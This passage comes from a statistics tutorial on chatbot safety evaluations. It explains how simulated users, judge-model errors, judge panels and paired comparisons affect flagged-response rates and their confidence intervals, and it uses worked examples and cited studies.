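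A psychologist who reviewed MindEval's conversations likewise found the simulated patients "too easy to work with", because they shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once.

In a safety test, simulated users could make the flagged-response rate either too low or too high. A simulated teenager who states a risk plainly is easier to respond to well than a real one who only hints at it, and a simulated user who accepts the first refusal doesn't test whether the chatbot would keep refusing. Both would make the measured rate too low. But testers often tell simulated users to keep pressing for a harmful answer, and if few real people press so hard, the rate will be too high. The customer-service results are good reason to expect an error of several points, but they aren't enough to estimate its size or direction for flagged responses.

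### Can simulation still rank chatbots?

Simulated users let testers run thousands of conversations, repeat them on every new version of a chatbot, and try dangerous situations without exposing a vulnerable person to a harmful answer. Simulation might also rank chatbots correctly even when every measured rate is wrong. If simulated users made every chatbot look five percentage points safer than it is, the differences between chatbots would stay the same.

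This defence assumes that the error is similar for every chatbot, which is not always true. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a simulated user who asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files, while the other delivered only instructions for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", which hid the difference between the agents.

MindEval's 86% agreement is encouraging, but it compares one simulated patient with another. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators against real users. They ranked nine agents that build things such as web apps, using about 1,000 real sessions per agent, and checked whether each simulator gave the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of agent pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best simulator scored 0.67, ordering 30 of the 36 pairs correctly,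 and another scored 0.44, ordering 26 correctly. With only nine agents, a ranking unrelated to the real one would score at least 0.44 about 6% of the time.

The simulator that scored 0.44 was closer to real users than the one with the best ranking, both in its overall behaviour and in how well it kept to each user's goals. Convincing messages do not guarantee a good ranking, so testers who want a ranking need to check it directly.

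Checks on simulators can also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated users ten faults, such as telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Each of three sets of quality measures, adapted from earlier studies, detected five or six. All three missed the favouritism, which is especially damaging to a ranking. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it in response to these gaps and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably.

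### Adding user models to the interval

Testers can account for the choice of user model by running the whole test with several user models. Suppose model A's testers repeat their 200 conversations with three more, keeping the scenarios and personas the same.

| User model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags out of 200 | 30 | 22 | 41 | 35 | 32 |
| Rate | 15% | 11% | 20.5% | 17.5% | 16% |

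The four rates have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Random variation between conversations alone would produce about 2.3 points. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of √(4.0² − 2.3²), or about 3.3 points, due to differences between user models.

With fixed scenarios and personas, the standard error from the first user model was 2.3 points. If the claim should also hold for other user models, the standard error must include the 3.3-point variation between them, which raises it to √(2.3² + 3.3²), or 4.0 points. Averaging over four user models halves this to 2.0, but four rates leave only 3 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18. The interval is 16% ± 6.4 points, or roughly 10% to 22%.

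The user model matters less if the claim also covers new scenarios and personas. Model A's standard error for that broader claim was already 6.6 points, and allowing for a single randomly chosen user model raises it only to 7.4. Having just ten scenarios and four personas limits the precision far more than having one user model.

It is hard to justify treating user models as a random sample, because there are few capable ones and several come from the same companies. Reports should therefore give the result for each user model alongside the average. A reader who sees that the flagged rate was 11% with one user model and 20.5% with another can judge how much the conclusion depends on which one was used.

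Adding user models cannot correct for habits that they all share, such as politeness. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend simulating broadly and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. In a mental-health test, these people would usually have to be adults playing a role, like the ten psychologists who posed as patients for MindEval.

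A small human check can detect only a large bias. Suppose role-players hold one conversation with model A for each of the 40 combinations of scenario and persona, and the judge flags 10 of the conversations, or 25%. The first user model's rate was 15%, so the difference is 10 points, with a standard error of about 7 points. The 95% interval for the bias runs from −4 to 24 points. Even that interval only compares the user model with psychologists playing distressed teenagers, and the psychologists may not write as real teenagers would.

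## How do a judge model's errors change the rate and its interval?

The intervals so far estimate how often the judge would flag model A. This can differ from how often model A misbehaves, because the judge misses some bad conversations and flags some acceptable ones. If human raters label a sample of conversations, testers can estimate both kinds of error and correct the rate. The correction adds uncertainty, and the corrected rate can be badly wrong when the judge makes different errors on different models.

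### Where the flags come from

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly bad conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves unflagged. "Truly bad" here means that careful human raters would call the conversation bad. Some flags are correct and others fall on acceptable conversations, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

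Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. In a test where 10 of 1,000 conversations are bad, the judge catches 9 of them but also flags about 50 of the 990 acceptable ones. The observed rate is 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. About 85% of the flags are false because there are 99 times as many acceptable conversations as bad ones, even though the judge is wrong about a smaller share of them. If none of the conversations were bad, the observed rate would still be about 5%.

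Misses lower the observed rate and false flags raise it. This judge misses 10% of the responses it should flag and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so the errors cancel when the true rate is one third. At any lower true rate, the observed rate is too high. Most safety tests have true rates below one third, so an imperfect judge will usually make a chatbot look worse than it is, unless the judge's sensitivity is very low.

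### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags bad and acceptable conversations equally often. Here it is 0.85. The correction changes model A's rate from 15% to 0.10/0.85, or 11.8%, and model B's from 24% to 0.19/0.85, or 22.4%. Of model A's 30 flags, about 21 are correct and 9 are false, and the judge missed two or three bad conversations. The gap between the models grows from 9 to 10.6 points because the correction uses the same judge error rates for both models, which divides the gap by J.

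The correction changes low rates the most in relative terms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the formula turns an observed 5% into 2.1% but leaves an observed 20% almost unchanged. The paper's main conclusions were the same with raw and corrected figures.

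The formula can also give impossible results. Model A had no flags on scenario 1, so its corrected rate there is −5.9%. Chance could explain this, or the judge's specificity could be higher on that scenario than elsewhere. Analysts normally replace a negative rate with zero.

### How uncertain are the error rates?

The correction also divides the standard error by J, so it would widen the interval even if testers knew the judge's error rates exactly. Model A's clustered standard error rises from 5.6 to 6.6 points. In practice, testers estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of conversations that have both a human label and a judge's verdict.

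Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that counts both kinds of uncertainty. Let V be the variance of the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. If the calibration set has m₁ bad and m₀ acceptable conversations, then

variance = [V + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Lee and colleagues assume independent responses, so their V is p(1 − p)/n for an observed rate p. For model A, we can instead set V to the square of the clustered standard error, 0.0031. If human raters labelled 50 truly bad and 100 acceptable conversations, the specificity term is 0.00037 and the sensitivity term is 0.00002. The corrected standard error is then 7.0 points, compared with 6.6 if the judge's error rates were known exactly. With the t multiplier for ten scenarios, the interval around 11.8%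 runs from 0% to 28%.

Estimating the judge's error rates from the calibration set adds little uncertainty here because the ten scenarios already leave so much. It matters more if the claim covers only these scenarios and personas. The standard error is then 2.7 points if the error rates are known and 3.6 points if they are estimated.

Almost all of the calibration error comes from specificity, because most conversations are acceptable. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the labels unequally, based on the observed rate and the judge's two error rates. For model A, their rule gives about four acceptable conversations for every bad one, or 120 acceptable and 30 bad instead of 100 and 50. Testers don't know the error rates in advance, so the method starts with a pilot set of about ten conversations of each kind.

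Their published interval also adds a few imaginary results to each count, much as the Wilson interval does, to improve coverage in small samples. For model A, the interval is 3.8% to 19.5% if all 200 conversations are independent, and 0% to 29% with the effective sample size of 40.

Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval on a simulated judge that accepted 30% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. Each simulated test had 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at all 21 true accuracies they tried, while the uncorrected interval's coverage was near zero at most of them. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, coverage was between 95% and 99% for six models, and the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

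Testers who already have human labels could also report the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding the judge makes the estimate more precise, assuming the same number of labels and an unlimited supply of judged responses. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity does so only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For our invented judge, the lower limit is about 8%. Below that, a random sample with human labels gives a more precise estimate than any number of judged conversations with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is a problem for safety tests of rare behaviour. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena did better than the labels alone, although the strongest came close.

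### When the judge errs differently on two models

The 10.6-point gap between models A and B depends on the judge having the same error rates for both. If model B writes long, sympathetic answers that the judge more often mistakes for endorsement, specificity might be only 0.90 on its conversations. Model B's corrected rate would then be 0.14/0.80, or 17.5%, and the gap would be about half as large.

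| | Observed | Specificity 0.95 on both | Specificity 0.90 on B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Model B | 24% | 22.4% | 17.5% |
| Gap | 9 points | 10.6 points | 5.7 points |

Nothing in the flags themselves shows which column is right. Testers can find out only by labelling conversations from both models.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias that results from applying one set of error rates to a model with different ones. If the assumed values come from the calibration set and θ is the model's true rate, then

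bias = [θ × (actual Se − assumed Se) + (1 − θ) × (assumed Sp − actual Sp)] / assumed J

For model B, the bias is 0.825 × 0.05/0.85, or 4.9 points, the difference between 22.4% and 17.5%. The estimated rates put two models in the wrong order if the difference between their biases favours the worse model by more than the gap between their true rates.

A judge's error rates can differ between models even if it isn't told which model it is grading, because models produce different kinds of transcripts. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three judges marked between 84% and 88% of truly successful runs as successful when the runs were short, but only 18% to 48% when they were long. An agent that works in longer runs would therefore get too little credit. Length may not be the cause, because long runs probably also involve harder tasks.

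Ameur and colleagues applied the same correction for judge errors to all four agents in a partly simulated benchmark. The correction never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time. Because the agents were set up to differ in ways that affected the judge, these results show how badly a shared correction can fail but provide little evidence of how often it does.

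*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure with real models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction divided that gap by 0.38, the judge's J on Qwen's answers, which put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. A shared correction always enlarges the raw gap, even when the gap is in the wrong direction.

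Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with an interval, before sharing a calibration set. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing, but a small one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet sharing turned a true gap of 0.3 points in Gemma's favour into one of 8.9 points in Qwen's. A judge can also have the same J on two models but different error rates. With sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.90 on model B, the judge would still have a J of 0.85, but B's corrected rate would be 16.5% instead of 22.4%.

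Separate calibration sets remove the shared-error problem but require twice as much labelling. The interval can still be very wide if the judge is weak: Fiedler's interval for the biology gap ran from −64 to +53 points with separate Rogan-Gladen corrections.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, measures the judge's net error on a random sample of the test and subtracts it from the judge's rate. It doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. For model A, with 40 human labels, the steps could be as follows.

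1. The judge decides on all 200 conversations and flags 15%.
2. The testers draw 40 of the 200 at random, and human raters label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The testers compare the two sets of verdicts. Suppose the judge flagged 7 of the 40 and the human raters called 6 bad, with 5 in common. The judge made two false flags and one miss, a net excess of one in 40, or 2.5 points.
4. Subtracting the excess from 15% gives a corrected rate of 12.5%.
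5. The interval allows for chance both in the 200 verdicts and in the 40 comparisons.

The rate from the human labels alone is 6 of 40, or 15%. The corrected rate is lower because the judge flagged 17.5% of the labelled conversations but only 15% of the whole test, which suggests the labelled sample happened to be slightly worse than average.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size. Its variance, when the labelled sample is separate from the test, is

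p(1 − p)/n + (share of labelled verdicts that are wrong − bias²)/m

where p is the observed rate, n the number of judged conversations and m the number of labels. False flags and misses cancel in the rate, but both add to the variance. A judge can therefore have no net bias and still give an imprecise estimate.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. It starts from the human rate in the labelled sample and adds a weight λ times the judge's rate on the whole test minus its rate on that sample, with the subtraction done first. Setting λ = 1 gives the 12.5% above, and λ = 0 gives the 15% from human labels alone. The data determine λ, which is close to zero for a useless judge. For model A, λ is about 0.68 and the corrected rate is 13.3%.

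Arawjo gives a formula for what the judge adds. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, and the testers label m of N conversations, the effective number of labels is

m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

In the example ρ² is 0.53, so 40 human labels combined with the judge give about as much precision as 69 human labels alone. If the conversations were independent, the standard error would fall from 5.6 points with the 40 human labels alone to 4.3 points with the judge added. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which increases the effective number of labels by about half, and not using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per model, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Testers need to use conversations outside the labelled sample to improve the judge's instructions, because a judge tuned on that sample will look more accurate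 there than it is elsewhere.

The interval must still account for clustering, and a convenient way to do this is to give every conversation a value. An unlabelled conversation's value is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. A labelled conversation's value is the verdict minus five times the judge's error (the verdict minus the human label), because each labelled conversation represents five. These 200 values average 12.5%, and the clustered formula applies to them as it does to flags.

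The Rogan-Gladen correction can use a calibration set with a different share of bad conversations from the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference needs the shares to match. In the calibration set of 50 bad and 100 acceptable conversations, the judge would miss five bad conversations and falsely flag five acceptable ones. These errors cancel, so prediction-powered inference would leave model A's rate at 15%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 11.8%.

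Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, does not assume that the judge's error rates carry over from one model to another, because it uses human labels on a random sample of each model's responses. In the four-agent benchmark of Ameur and colleagues, random human audits based on the same principle kept the bias below 0.3 points, with interval coverage of 94% to 95%. PPI++ performed best of the methods Fiedler compared, though in biology it still overestimated Gemma's lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points. For a safety test that compares models, labeling a new random sample from each model is the better choice if the testers can afford it.

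### High agreement and false findings

High agreement with human raters, which researchers often cite to justify using a judge, does not guarantee an accurate comparison between models. A common measure of agreement for yes-or-no verdicts is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Our judge agrees with human raters on 94% of model A's conversations, with a kappa of 0.76, conventionally called "substantial". On model B, where its specificity is 0.90, its kappa is 0.70. Yet the judge's raw verdicts overstate the gap between the models by more than half.

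Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that were truly equal, using judges with varying bias and noise, and counted how often a standard test on the judge's scores found a significant difference. The test should find one in 5% of comparisons. For yes-or-no verdicts, false findings became less common as kappa rose, but still occurred in about 37% of tests at a kappa of 0.81. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

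Better agreement with human raters can make matters worse, probably because the low random noise that produces it also makes a small, consistent bias toward one condition easier to detect. Larger tests have the same effect. If models A and B both had a true rate of 11.8%, but the judge's specificity was 0.95 on one and 0.90 on the other, their observed rates would differ by 4.4 points. That difference is 1.2 standard errors with 200 independent conversations per model but 3.7 with 2,000, where the judge's error would look like a real difference between the models.

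Arawjo also found this problem in real data. Six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, and their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more. The models' average scores differed significantly between four essay topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores for the same 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). After correction using prediction-powered inference and 30 human labels per topic, the test reported this false difference in only 5% of 300 random choices of those labels.

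### When the correction fails

A weak judge makes any correction unreliable. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a standard error of 5.6 points becomes 28 points at a J of 0.2. Low sensitivity is especially dangerous because it makes a chatbot look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about 20% of the known defect patterns in agents that handle customer transactions. If such a judge flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's error rates.

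If that judge flags nothing, we can still calculate an upper limit for the true rate. With no flags in 200 independent conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the flag rate. The true rate is at most the flag rate divided by the sensitivity, so at a sensitivity of 0.2 its limit is 7.5%. The sensitivity and the rate must refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* calls its calculation an order-of-magnitude illustration partly because it combines a sensitivity for patterns of defects with a rate for single turns.

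Having few labels can make corrected rates unreliable even when the judge is good. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether recommended items really exist in a catalogue, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were negative. Perfect agreement between the judge and a small set of labels is also misleading, because the correction then treats the judge as error-free. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each model, one false flag and one miss, which keeps the estimated bias at zero but makes its uncertainty greater than zero.

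How testers choose the conversations to label matters as much as how many they label. Oversampling flagged conversations, where most of the bad behaviour is, distorts the estimates of the judge's accuracy. Suppose human raters label all 30 of model A's flagged conversations and 30 of the 170 unflagged ones. They would find about 21 bad conversations among the flagged ones and probably none or one among the rest. The judge's sensitivity would appear to be about 98% and its specificity 77%, and the corrected rate would be about −11%, which is impossible. The testers can correct for the oversampling by counting each labelled, unflagged conversation 170/30 times, but only because they know how likely each conversation was to be chosen, which they wouldn't know if someone had picked the sample by eye.

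The corrections also treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the raters agree or settle disputes by a fixed rule. If one rater considers 10% of conversations bad and another 20%, the "true rate" depends on whom the testers hired, and no formula can show which rater is right. Averaging the labels of several independent raters reduces random mistakes, but raters may also disagree about what counts as, say, encouraging a delusion. In that case, a report should give the agreement between human raters and show how the corrected rate changes with each rater's labels. Raters should not see the judge's verdict before labelling. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this draws raters' labels towards the judge's.

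### Inconsistent judges and strict judges

A judge model's errors can be random, varying between runs on the same transcript, or consistent, recurring on every run. Repeating the judgement helps only with random errors.

Judge models make random errors even when testers remove as much randomness as they can. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as predictable as possible. Its verdicts flipped 6.4% of the time on average, and all ten agreed on 80% of the prompts. The overall winner was the same in all ten runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges at the more random temperature of 1 changed about 14% of their verdicts on average, and one judge's rate reached 56% on a single reasoning task.

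The earlier intervals already include this variation, because it adds to the differences between repeats. But in a yes-or-no test, random errors also bias the rate, because most conversations are acceptable and a mistake on an acceptable conversation can only add a flag. If each reading of an acceptable conversation had an independent 5% chance of a wrong flag, taking the majority of three readings would raise the judge's specificity from 95% to 99.3%. Specificity would stay at 95% if the judge wrongly flagged the same 5% of acceptable conversations on every reading.

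Real judges are closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge, and majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy.

A judge's consistency is poor evidence of its accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how well 15 judges reproduced their own verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of general two-turn questions. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It was also the most swayed by the order of the answers, changing its verdict on 19% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but changed its verdict on only 3.5% of pairs.

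### Several judges

Strictness that differs from judge to judge can average out over a panel. *CyclicJudge* separates it from random noise. Suppose K judges, drawn from a panel of T, all score the same n scenarios with m conversations each. The variance of the average score is

σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(conversation)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (T − K)/(T − 1)

The first three terms shrink as testers add scenarios. The last term comes from differences in strictness between judges. It depends only on the number of judges and disappears when the whole panel takes part.

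On MindEval, which has 50 scenarios and scores from 1 to 5, the judge variance ranged from 0.13 to 0.52 across the five models tested, while the scenario variance ranged from 0.005 to 0.034. For GPT-5.2's average score, the choice of a single judge contributes a standard error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.02 from the choice of scenarios. A judge's strictness on one test also doesn't reliably predict its strictness on another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

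A judge changes the ranking of models when it favours some of them, often itself, but not when it is equally strict with all of them. On MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own sessions 0.41 points above the panel average and every other model's sessions below it. To measure the effect of such preferences, *CyclicJudge* repeatedly drew one judge at random and compared its ranking with the full panel's. The top model differed in 20% of draws on MindEval and 51% on MT-Bench. The 20% is consistent with the MindEval rankings, where only one of the five judges, Qwen 2.5 7B, put GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude.

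The paper's remedy is to rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the conversations. This requires no more judgements than using one judge throughout. With five judgements per scenario, the top model on MT-Bench differed from the panel's choice in 20% of resamplings when the judges rotated, and in 27% when all five scored a single conversation per scenario.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, show that a medical finding can reverse depending on which model judges the answers. They varied the writing style of simulated patients' mental-health questions and used three judges to label, among other things, whether each answer advised the patient to seek medical care. Questions lacking detail led to this advice significantly more often than detailed ones according to one judge's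 labels, but significantly less often according to another's labels of the same answers. The average kappa between judges was 0.118, barely better than chance. All three were small open models, and stronger judges would probably agree more, but one judge's results alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

A panel of judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. The design-effect formula applies to panels too, with judges in place of conversations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine judges was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and found that using different model families or prompt styles did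 not eliminate the shared errors.

The average of a panel of judges can also be wrong. *CyclicJudge* uses this average as the reference for every comparison, and notes that it retains any bias the judges share. If all five judges mistake a sympathetic tone for endorsement, rotating them will give a precise estimate that still contains that mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine judges were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Because the panel was unanimous on those items, only the human labels revealed the errors.

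## What can be said of two models whose intervals overlap?

With clustered standard errors, model A's rate of 15% has an interval from 2% to 28%, and model B's rate of 24% has one from 6% to 42%. Although these intervals overlap a lot, the test did find a difference between the models. Both models faced the same ten scenarios, and a comparison scenario by scenario puts model B's rate between 1.5 and 16.5 percentage points above model A's.

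### Why overlap is not a test

Suppose two models have independent rates with the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of its rate, so if the intervals just touch, the rates are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²) = √2s, or about 1.41s. This is less than 2s because the two errors are rarely both extreme in opposite directions. The difference is 3.92/√2 ≈ 2.77 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.

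A difference reaches p = 0.05 at only 1.96 standard errors, which here is a gap of 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant at the 5% level even though the intervals overlap. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On Judging the Significance of Differences*, compared the overlap method with the standard test. The overlap method is more conservative, so it misses more real differences. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, refers readers to their article and lists "overlap means no significant difference" among common false readings.

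The CBU statistics Wiki, from a Cambridge research unit in psychology and neuroscience, gives rules of thumb for reading intervals on a chart. If two intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, and if they overlap by half the length of one arm, it is about 0.05. For intervals of equal width, the exact figures are 0.006 and 0.04. The figures change when one interval is much wider than the other. For example, if one is five times as wide, touching corresponds to p = 0.02.

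Researchers can also draw intervals for which the overlap rule works, as Goldstein and Healy proposed in 1995. If the standard errors are equal, each arm should be 1.39 standard errors long, which gives 83% intervals, often given as 84%. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, an experiment on cheating at dice, uses error bars adjusted this way. Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, traces the mathematics to John Tukey and recommends these intervals because the overlap rule holds for no conventional error bar. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, make recommendations for situations with no standard test.

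For safety tests, these adjusted intervals are a poor substitute for an interval for the difference between the two rates. Readers would probably mistake them for 95% intervals and think each rate is more precise than it is. The adjustment also assumes that the two rates are independent, which is rarely true when both models face the same scenarios.

### Separate intervals that establish nothing

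Checking for overlap is a cautious test only if the intervals are correct. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a medical review that uses the 84% rule, says that significance "cannot be doubted" when 95% intervals do not overlap. That is too strong, because intervals that ignore clustering can be far apart even when the data provide little evidence of a difference.

Suppose testers ran model A on ten scenarios and model B on ten different ones, with 100 conversations per scenario. If the scenario rates matched those in our data set, the clustered standard errors would still be 5.6 points for A and 7.9 for B, because each model has only ten scenarios. The correct interval for the difference would run from −11 to 29 points, so B's higher rate may only reflect harder scenarios. Intervals that treat all conversations as independent would wrongly make the difference look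 certain, because they would be four points apart, at 12.8% to 17.2% for A and 21.4% to 26.6% for B.

Even correct clustered intervals do not account for a judge that wrongly flags more of one model's acceptable responses than the other's.

### The variance of a difference

When both models are tested on the same scenarios, a sample that happens to include unusually many hard ones raises both rates. Subtracting one rate from the other removes much of this shared error.

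To see how much disappears, let a be the error in model A's rate (its distance from the true rate) and b the error in model B's. The error in the difference is b − a, and its square is b² + a² − 2ab. Averaging over repetitions of the test gives

variance of the difference = variance of B's rate + variance of A's rate − 2 × covariance

The covariance is the average of ab. It is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign and zero if they are independent. If r is the correlation between the two models' scenario rates, the standard error is

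SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With equal standard errors, a correlation of r between two models' scores reduces the variance of their difference by the fraction r. Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason and calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra data. Miller's worked example understates the gain for a correlation of 0.5. In the example, the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half.

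Pairing removes only the error that the models share. Differences between repeats are random and separate for each model, so they do not cancel.

Readers cannot calculate a paired standard error from two published intervals, because they don't know the correlation between the two models' results. Miller therefore suggests a table that gives the difference between each pair of models, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation. Publishing each model's flags for each scenario would be better, because readers could then compare any two models.

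### Models A and B, four ways

Subtracting model A's flags from model B's in each scenario gives 0, 1, 2, −1, 3, 0, 5, 0, 4 and 4. The average difference is 1.8 flags out of 20, or 9 percentage points. Model B had more flags in six scenarios, fewer in one and the same number in three.

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for B minus A | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations independent | 3.9 points | 1 to 17 points | 0.02 |
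| Clustered by scenario, not paired | 9.7 points | −11 to 29 points | 0.37 |
| Paired by scenario | 3.3 points | 1.5 to 16.5 points | 0.02 |
| Exact sign-flip test | – | – | 0.047 |

If all conversations were independent, the standard error of the difference would combine the two naive standard errors to give √(2.5² + 3.0²) = 3.9 points. In the clustered but unpaired analysis, standard errors of 5.6 and 7.9 points combine to give 9.7, and the t multiplier with 18 degrees of freedom is 2.10.

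The paired analysis uses only the ten differences. Their standard deviation is 10.5 points, so the standard error is 10.5/√10, or 3.3 points. With 9 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.262, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 16.5 points. The covariance formula gives the same standard error, using the correlation of 0.93 between the two models' scenario rates. Both models do worst in scenarios 9 and 10, and neither is flagged in scenario 1.

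The independent and paired analyses give nearly the same interval in this data set because two errors in the independent analysis happen to cancel. Treating the conversations as independent makes the standard error too small by ignoring the clustering and too large by ignoring the pairing. If the correlation had been 0.5, the paired standard error would have been 7.0 points and the paired interval would have run from −7 to 25. The independent interval would still have been 1 to 17, because it does not depend on the correlation.

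The sign-flip test makes no assumption about the shape of the data. If the models were equally prone to misbehave in every scenario, each difference would be as likely to favour A as B, so we can reverse its sign at random. The three ties have no sign to reverse, which leaves seven differences and 2⁷ = 128 patterns of signs. The actual total of the differences is 18. Of the 128 patterns, three total 18 or more and three total −18 or less, so the p-value is 6/128, or 0.047.

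This is the same method as the wild cluster bootstrap. The symmetry it assumes was clearly false for model A's rate alone, but here it follows from the hypothesis being tested, because swapping the labels "A" and "B" changes nothing if the two models are identical.

This result depends on the size of the differences. A sign test, which counts only how many scenarios went each way (six and one), gives p = 0.125. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size but ignores their exact values, again gives 0.047.

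The data therefore give only moderate evidence that model B is worse. Without scenario 7, which has the largest gap, the paired p-value would have been 0.05. The small standard error may also be partly due to luck. Random variation between repeats would by itself produce a standard error of 3.4 points, slightly more than the 3.3 observed, so the ten differences vary no more than they would if model B were worse by the same amount in every scenario. The differences in a new set of ten scenarios could easily vary more, and the t multiplier allows for this.

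### One response to each prompt

Many safety tests give each model a fixed list of prompts and collect one response to each. Two models' responses to the same prompt then have four possible outcomes: both are flagged, only the first model's is, only the second model's is, or neither is. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 unrelated prompts, again with flagged rates of 15% and 24%.

| | B flagged | B not flagged |
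|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 11 | 4 |
| A not flagged | 13 | 72 |

McNemar's test uses only the 17 prompts on which the verdicts differ, because the other 83 don't indicate which model is worse. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would be 0.049. This exact version of the test is conservative because counts come in whole numbers, which also makes the Clopper-Pearson interval conservative. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.031.

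The test gives a p-value but no range for the difference. The Bonett-Price interval supplies one. It adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction, so the adjusted shares are 14/102 = 13.7% for "only B flagged" and 5/102 = 4.9% for "only A flagged". If we call these shares u and v, the interval is

(u − v) ± 1.96 × √[(u + v − (u − v)²)/(n + 2)]

The paired interval for the difference between the two models runs from 0.6 to 17.0 points on the 100 prompts, which agrees with the mid-p test. An ordinary unpaired interval for the same data would run from −2 to 20 points.

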